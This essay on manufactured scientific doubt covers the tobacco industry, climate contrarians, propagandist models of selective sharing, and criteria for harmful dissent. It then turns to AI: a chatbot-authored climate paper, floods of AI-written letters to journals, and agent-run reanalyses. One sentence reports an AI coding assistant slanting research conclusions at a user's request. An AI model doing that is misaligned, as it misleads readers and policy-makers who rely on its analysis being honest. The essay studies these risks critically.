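In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway reconstructed the best-known campaign of manufactured doubt from tobacco company documents released through lawsuits. After newspapers reported in 1953 that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed cancer, the heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm. In 1954 a prominent geneticist took charge of their new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. That year the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet that stressed studies favourable to smoking and questioned the others. The companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

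Some of the science the tobacco companies supported was good. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, and his work helped the companies because it gave people something other than cigarettes to blame.

Oreskes and Conway found similar methods in the dispute over climate change. The George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, promoted contrarian claims about global warming. One of its founders, the physicist Frederick Seitz, had earlier helped a tobacco company distribute research grants.

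History alone can't show how much the tobacco companies' campaign to create doubt delayed regulation, because smoking was popular, even among doctors and legislators, and the companies also gave money to politicians.

### Misleading people with honest studies

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, tested whether such a campaign could work even if nobody faked anything. They started from Zollman's model, in which researchers test a new treatment only while they think it is the better one. They added policy-makers, who listen to some of the researchers but do no experiments, and a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those that make the better treatment look worse.

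Suppose 20 scientists each try the treatment on ten patients in every round. It works 55% of the time, and people want to know whether the true rate is 55% or 45%. The evidence on this question depends only on how many more successes than failures there are. The average study has one surplus success. But about five of the 20 studies will have more failures than successes by chance, with about three surplus failures each, so the propagandist can report about 16 surplus failures a round. A policy-maker who listens to ten scientists hears of about ten surplus successes from them, fewer than the propagandist's 16 surplus failures, so she grows more confident of the wrong answer. She needs to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists for the evidence she hears to favor the right answer. If she notices when the propagandist repeats a study she already knows and doesn't count it twice, nine are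 enough.

In the simulations, under a wide range of conditions, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policy-makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Adding scientists often misled policy-makers further if they still listened to the same number of scientists, because the propagandist had more results to share that were misleading by chance. AI-led science could have the same effect if it produces many more studies than people can read.

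Larger studies helped a great deal. If two scientists treated 100 patients each, instead of 20 treating ten each, the propagandist would have on average fewer than two surplus failures to report each round, while the scientists would have 20 surplus successes. Weatherall and colleagues therefore suggest that funders pay for a few large studies rather than many small ones. This could disadvantage contrarians, who may depend on small grants. The other suggestion, that scientists combine small studies before publishing, would hurt dissenters less.

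The propagandist can also pay for studies, which work best when they are tiny. A company with 1,000 patients could count each patient as a separate study and publish only the roughly 450 failures. But sharing other people's unlucky results is often more effective, and it is cheaper and harder to detect.

These results complicate the case for transient diversity. Long disagreement can stop scientists from settling on a bad theory, but if the propagandist is winning, every extra round of debate misleads the public further. Even a well-meaning journalist can slow learning. When a simulated journalist shared one result from each side every round, policy-makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist shared everything. So if an AI system adds the mouse result to its answer about the gut drug, it should also say how much evidence there is on each side.

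The policy-makers in the model never question why the propagandist sends only results that favor one side. Real people might, though they might also conclude that they can't trust anyone. The simulations show that selective sharing can mislead people, and Weatherall and colleagues use the historical record to argue that it did so in the case of tobacco.

### Four conditions for harmful dissent

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can separate harmful dissent from the useful kind. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, think it is possible in some cases. They don't rely on motives, because outsiders can rarely establish them and because a desire for money or fame sometimes helps science. They propose that dissent from a claim impedes knowledge if it meets all four of these conditions:

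- wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences outside science;
- the dissenting research violates established standards;
- the research avoids errors that would hurt producers by risking more errors that would hurt the public;
- the two kinds of error would fall largely on different people.

About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, found signs of harm, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. Using this strain made a false alarm less likely but a missed danger more likely, and it went against expert guidance on choosing test animals.

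Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the "hockey stick" graph that Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998 and extended in 1999, which shows temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century after centuries of little change. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither a climate scientist, attributed the shape first to bad data and then to the statistical method. Biddle and Leuschner say the two critics first used an incorrect version of the data and later discarded a pattern that represented real warming. In 2005 a congressman, Joe Barton, cited press coverage of the criticism and demanded that Mann disclose his funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann needed legal advice to respond, and called the task "a major time sink."

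A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences largely supported the graph, with high confidence for the past 400 years and less for earlier centuries. It also agreed with the critics that the original statistical method could bias the shape of such a graph, although this made little difference to the result. This makes the example less clear-cut than Biddle and Leuschner suggest. Critics can be right about a method but wrong about the conclusion, and politicians can use their criticism without caring whether they are right about either.

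Biddle and Leuschner also worry that attacks frighten other scientists. UN climate reports have tended to underestimate sea-level rise, and some climate scientists have said they soften their claims to avoid attack. Another plausible explanation for the underestimates is that scientists traditionally fear false alarms more than missed dangers. In *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt*, Biddle, Leuschner and Ian James Kidd add that such attacks can encourage intellectual vices in the people exposed to them. If scientists under constant attack become closed-minded, honest dissenters would suffer too.

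### Trust instead of criteria

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply that every criterion for identifying manufactured doubt also catches valuable dissent or mainstream science. They add in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that the usual remedies could make matters worse. Furman's review of the book, also titled *The Fight against Doubt*, recounts their examples. A rule against financial interests would exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who had investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the UN climate panel and had invested in alternative energy. Rules about credentials or good faith fail in similar ways.

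They recommend building warranted trust, meaning trust that scientists have earned, because it lets a society tolerate a lot of bad dissent. They think Duesberg's views on HIV would have done little damage in South Africa if President Mbeki had not already mistrusted mainstream scientists, whom he suspected of racism. Scientists can earn trust by stating their values openly, inviting public criticism and making their profession more diverse.

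Furman objects that the public often can't see the values in research. Economists who measure consumer prices, for example, have to decide how much weight to give different households, and it takes training to notice that this is a value judgement. The public would find an AI consensus even harder to examine.

### A test on tobacco and saccharin

Dissent about ulcers is an easy case for Biddle and Leuschner, because Warren and Marshall were not protecting producers at the public's expense. Saccharin is a harder case. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener after rats fed large amounts developed bladder tumours, and an industry group paid for advertisements against the ban. Later research found that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not seem to occur in people, and in 2000 the US National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of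 suspected causes of cancer.

In 1977 the objections would have met three of the four conditions fairly clearly. A mistake could have had severe consequences, the objectors wanted to avoid errors that hurt producers, and consumers would have been harmed by a missed danger. The fourth condition, that the objections violated established standards, is debatable. Regulators conventionally treated a substance that causes cancer in animals as a danger to people, and the objectors wanted an exception. Biddle and Leuschner could reply that asking for an exception is different from doing bad research. But the verdict then depends on who writes the standards. If the five AI systems set them for research on the gut drug, a laboratory that rejected their simulation methods would automatically violate the standards.

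The tobacco campaign poses the opposite problem, because much of the research that the companies promoted followed the rules. Biddle and Leuschner can accept that their conditions miss some harmful campaigns, since they offer them only as sufficient conditions. Le Bihan and Amadi's account in *On epistemically detrimental dissent* fits tobacco better. They argue that skewed science and effective dissemination are the stable causes of harm, while severe consequences and hidden agendas only make the harm easier to bring about. Their account would also cover honest studies that a sponsor had selected, if selection counts as skewing the science.

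In *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, Intemann and de Melo-Martin argue that the response to manufactured doubt should focus mainly on promoting warranted trust. Such trust would have protected saccharin's defenders, since nobody would have needed to silence them while the research continued. It would have worked less well against the tobacco companies, who hired an eminent scientist partly because people trusted eminent scientists. Their focus on trust is not exclusive, so exposing a company that hides its results seems compatible with their view. It would also give people a better reason to trust everyone else.

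### What AI adds

In March 2025 Cohler, Legates and colleagues (2025) credited the chatbot Grok 3 as first author of *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis*. They argued that natural processes, not human emissions, explain most warming. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* reports that Grok wrote most of the text and the human authors then edited it. The journal, published by the Norwegian Climate Realists, accepted the paper 12 days after submission. The journal's stated aim is to publish work that contradicts the UN's climate panel. A blog post sharing the paper drew more than a million views, and a copy of the paper is on the Alaska Legislature's website.

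The Bangkok Post article *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial* reports experts' concern about flawed AI research that people market as neutral. The concern is reasonable, since an AI system can slant its conclusions just because a user asks, as Claude Code did for Alizadeh and colleagues.

Some of the paper's errors are easy to find. It states that oceans absorb about five billion tonnes of carbon a year and land about three, and that this neutralises the ten billion that people emit. Those figures leave two billion tonnes in the air every year. Other errors take longer to explain. The paper stresses that a carbon dioxide molecule stays in the air for only about four years, which is roughly right. But another molecule from the sea or from plants usually replaces it, so the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air falls much more slowly.

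AI also makes it easier to write critical letters to journals. In *An Emerging Issue in Journal Publishing*, Morley, Kost and colleagues (2025) describe an unusually incisive letter about a recent paper, sent to the medical education journal they edit. The letter mostly repeated limitations that the paper had already admitted. Three detection tools estimated that AI had written between 46% and 100% of it, a range that shows the tools are not precise. The editors also found that the letter writers had published nearly 100 other critical letters across many fields.

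In *Robot pen pals*, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 730,000 letters published since 2005. A small group of authors rose from the bottom 5% of letter writers before 2023 to the top 5% in 2023–2025, largely displacing other letter writers. The timing suggests AI was responsible but does not prove it. According to *Pandora's Box*, the group's letters appeared in 1,930 journals, with 175 letters in *The Lancet* alone. McGill University describes a physician who had published no letters before 2025 and then published 84 on 58 topics. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* reports a 376% rise in the number of authors who published ten or more letters in their debut year.

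These authors seem to want longer CVs, not to protect an industry. But a company could use the same method to bury an inconvenient finding in objections. Journals can publish only so many letters, so the extra letters may crowd out honest critics.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of experts' time such material takes. If a chatbot-written letter took five minutes to produce and the researchers it criticises needed three hours to answer it, 84 letters would take their author seven hours to produce and the researchers 252 hours to answer.

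Reanalysing old data could be another easy way to manufacture doubt. A company could run a system like Gao and Xiao's on a study it disliked and publish only the analyses that failed to support the finding.

AI could also help counter manufactured doubt. A system that read every study on a question would be like a policy-maker who listened to all 20 scientists. It could recognise a study that a propagandist had repeated and match a new letter to an existing answer. This protection would fail if sponsors had kept the unfavourable studies unpublished.

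### When a government sponsors dissent

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It directs US agencies to rely on science that is reproducible, open about its uncertainties and subject to unbiased peer review, and to make room for dissenting views. Its defenders argue that failed replications have damaged public confidence and that officials should welcome scepticism. Many scientists support those standards, but thousands signed an open letter against the order. It puts a senior appointee in charge of investigating alleged violations, and critics fear that political officials could use the rules to discredit findings they dislike.

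Two months later the Department of Energy published a report on climate change by five researchers who doubt parts of the consensus. They included McKitrick, John Christy and Roy Spencer. Other people had used earlier work by Christy and Spencer to attack a lead author of a UN climate report. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the department's report when it proposed withdrawing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

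Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented the report as a way to open a debate that had become too closed, and the department invited public comments. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because the authors signed their names, everyone knew who had commissioned them, and critics could answer each claim in public.

More than 85 scientists wrote a response to the report that ran to over 400 pages. The climate news site Carbon Brief asked specialists to check the report, and they identified more than 100 statements that they considered false or misleading. For example, the report used a study of how plants respond to carbon dioxide to suggest that economic models understate the benefits to crops, but Delphine Deryng, a lead author for the UN panel, pointed out that the study was about natural ecosystems. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory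 committees, which requires open meetings and balanced membership.

Government support therefore gave these dissenters a hearing that most journals would not have given them, but it also let their report influence policy before independent specialists had reviewed it. The department could have paid for the same work and waited for the answers. Mbeki made a similar mistake with Duesberg, since he could have paid for research into an unlikely theory without delaying treatment.

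### Calling honest critics manufacturers of doubt

People in power can also accuse honest critics of manufacturing doubt. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading false statements after he warned colleagues about a new illness similar to SARS. He was right that a dangerous virus was spreading.

AI companies have some of the same tools. In 2025 OpenAI, which Elon Musk was suing, sent subpoenas to several nonprofit groups that had criticised it. The company said it had good reason to ask who was funding them. Encode, one of the groups, denied that Musk funded it and accused OpenAI of intimidation. The dispute was about the company's conduct rather than a scientific claim, but a developer could treat a laboratory the same way.

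A developer could also change how its system describes the laboratory. If the system described the mouse result as part of an industry campaign, doctors would see the accusation before the evidence. An independent body should therefore decide whether to attach such a label, and the system should report the objection even if the label is attached.

Even good arguments about bias can be misused to discredit research. Barton commissioned a report from the statistician Edward Wegman that portrayed climate scientists as an insular network. Scientists who share assumptions do make correlated errors, but working together does not prove them wrong. A journal later retracted a similar analysis by Wegman and others for plagiarism.

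### Rules for conduct and rules for content

A content rule forbids a claim, for example that smoking is harmless. A conduct rule limits how people argue for any claim. Tobacco and saccharin show how differently such rules would work:

| Rule | Effect on the tobacco campaign | Effect on saccharin's defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Reject work that disputes the consensus | Stops it, but only once there is a consensus | Silences people who turned out to be right |
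| Disclose who paid | Little, since the companies announced that they were paying for the committee | Little |
| Publish every study you paid for | Exposes the companies' own findings | Little, if they have nothing to hide |
| Address the existing answer before repeating a claim | Slows the repetition | Little, if a fair judge decides what counts as an answer |

Disclosure is the most common of these rules, and it is worth having because it lets readers know when to look more closely. It would not have been enough in the case of tobacco, because the companies hid mainly their results.

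Requiring researchers to register studies in advance and publish every result would make doubt harder to manufacture. Suppose a company registers 1,000 one-patient studies of a treatment but publishes only the 450 in which it failed. Readers can work out that the treatment probably succeeded in the other 550. The same rule could require anyone who uses AI agents to reanalyse a study to publish a log of every analysis they ran. This would be difficult to enforce, since a company could run agents privately and log only the analyses it liked. Journals could at least refuse reanalyses without a log, and courts could penalise false logs.

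A rule against repeating answered claims needs more care, because someone has to judge whether an answer is adequate. Longino's tempered equality gives a principle for judging this, but if the judge is the developer whose system made the disputed claim, the rule protects the AI consensus from its critics. Critics should be able to appeal to someone the developer neither chose nor pays, and new evidence should always reopen the question.

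Conduct rules can also burden honest people. A small laboratory has fewer staff to fill in forms than a tobacco company. A rule that requires everyone to answer the same questions in advance is also harder to abuse than one that lets a company or an official choose whom to question. Under such a rule, the laboratory with the mice could take money from the maker of a rival drug, as long as it disclosed the funding and published all ten studies. Doctors could then see whether the other eight supported the receptor.
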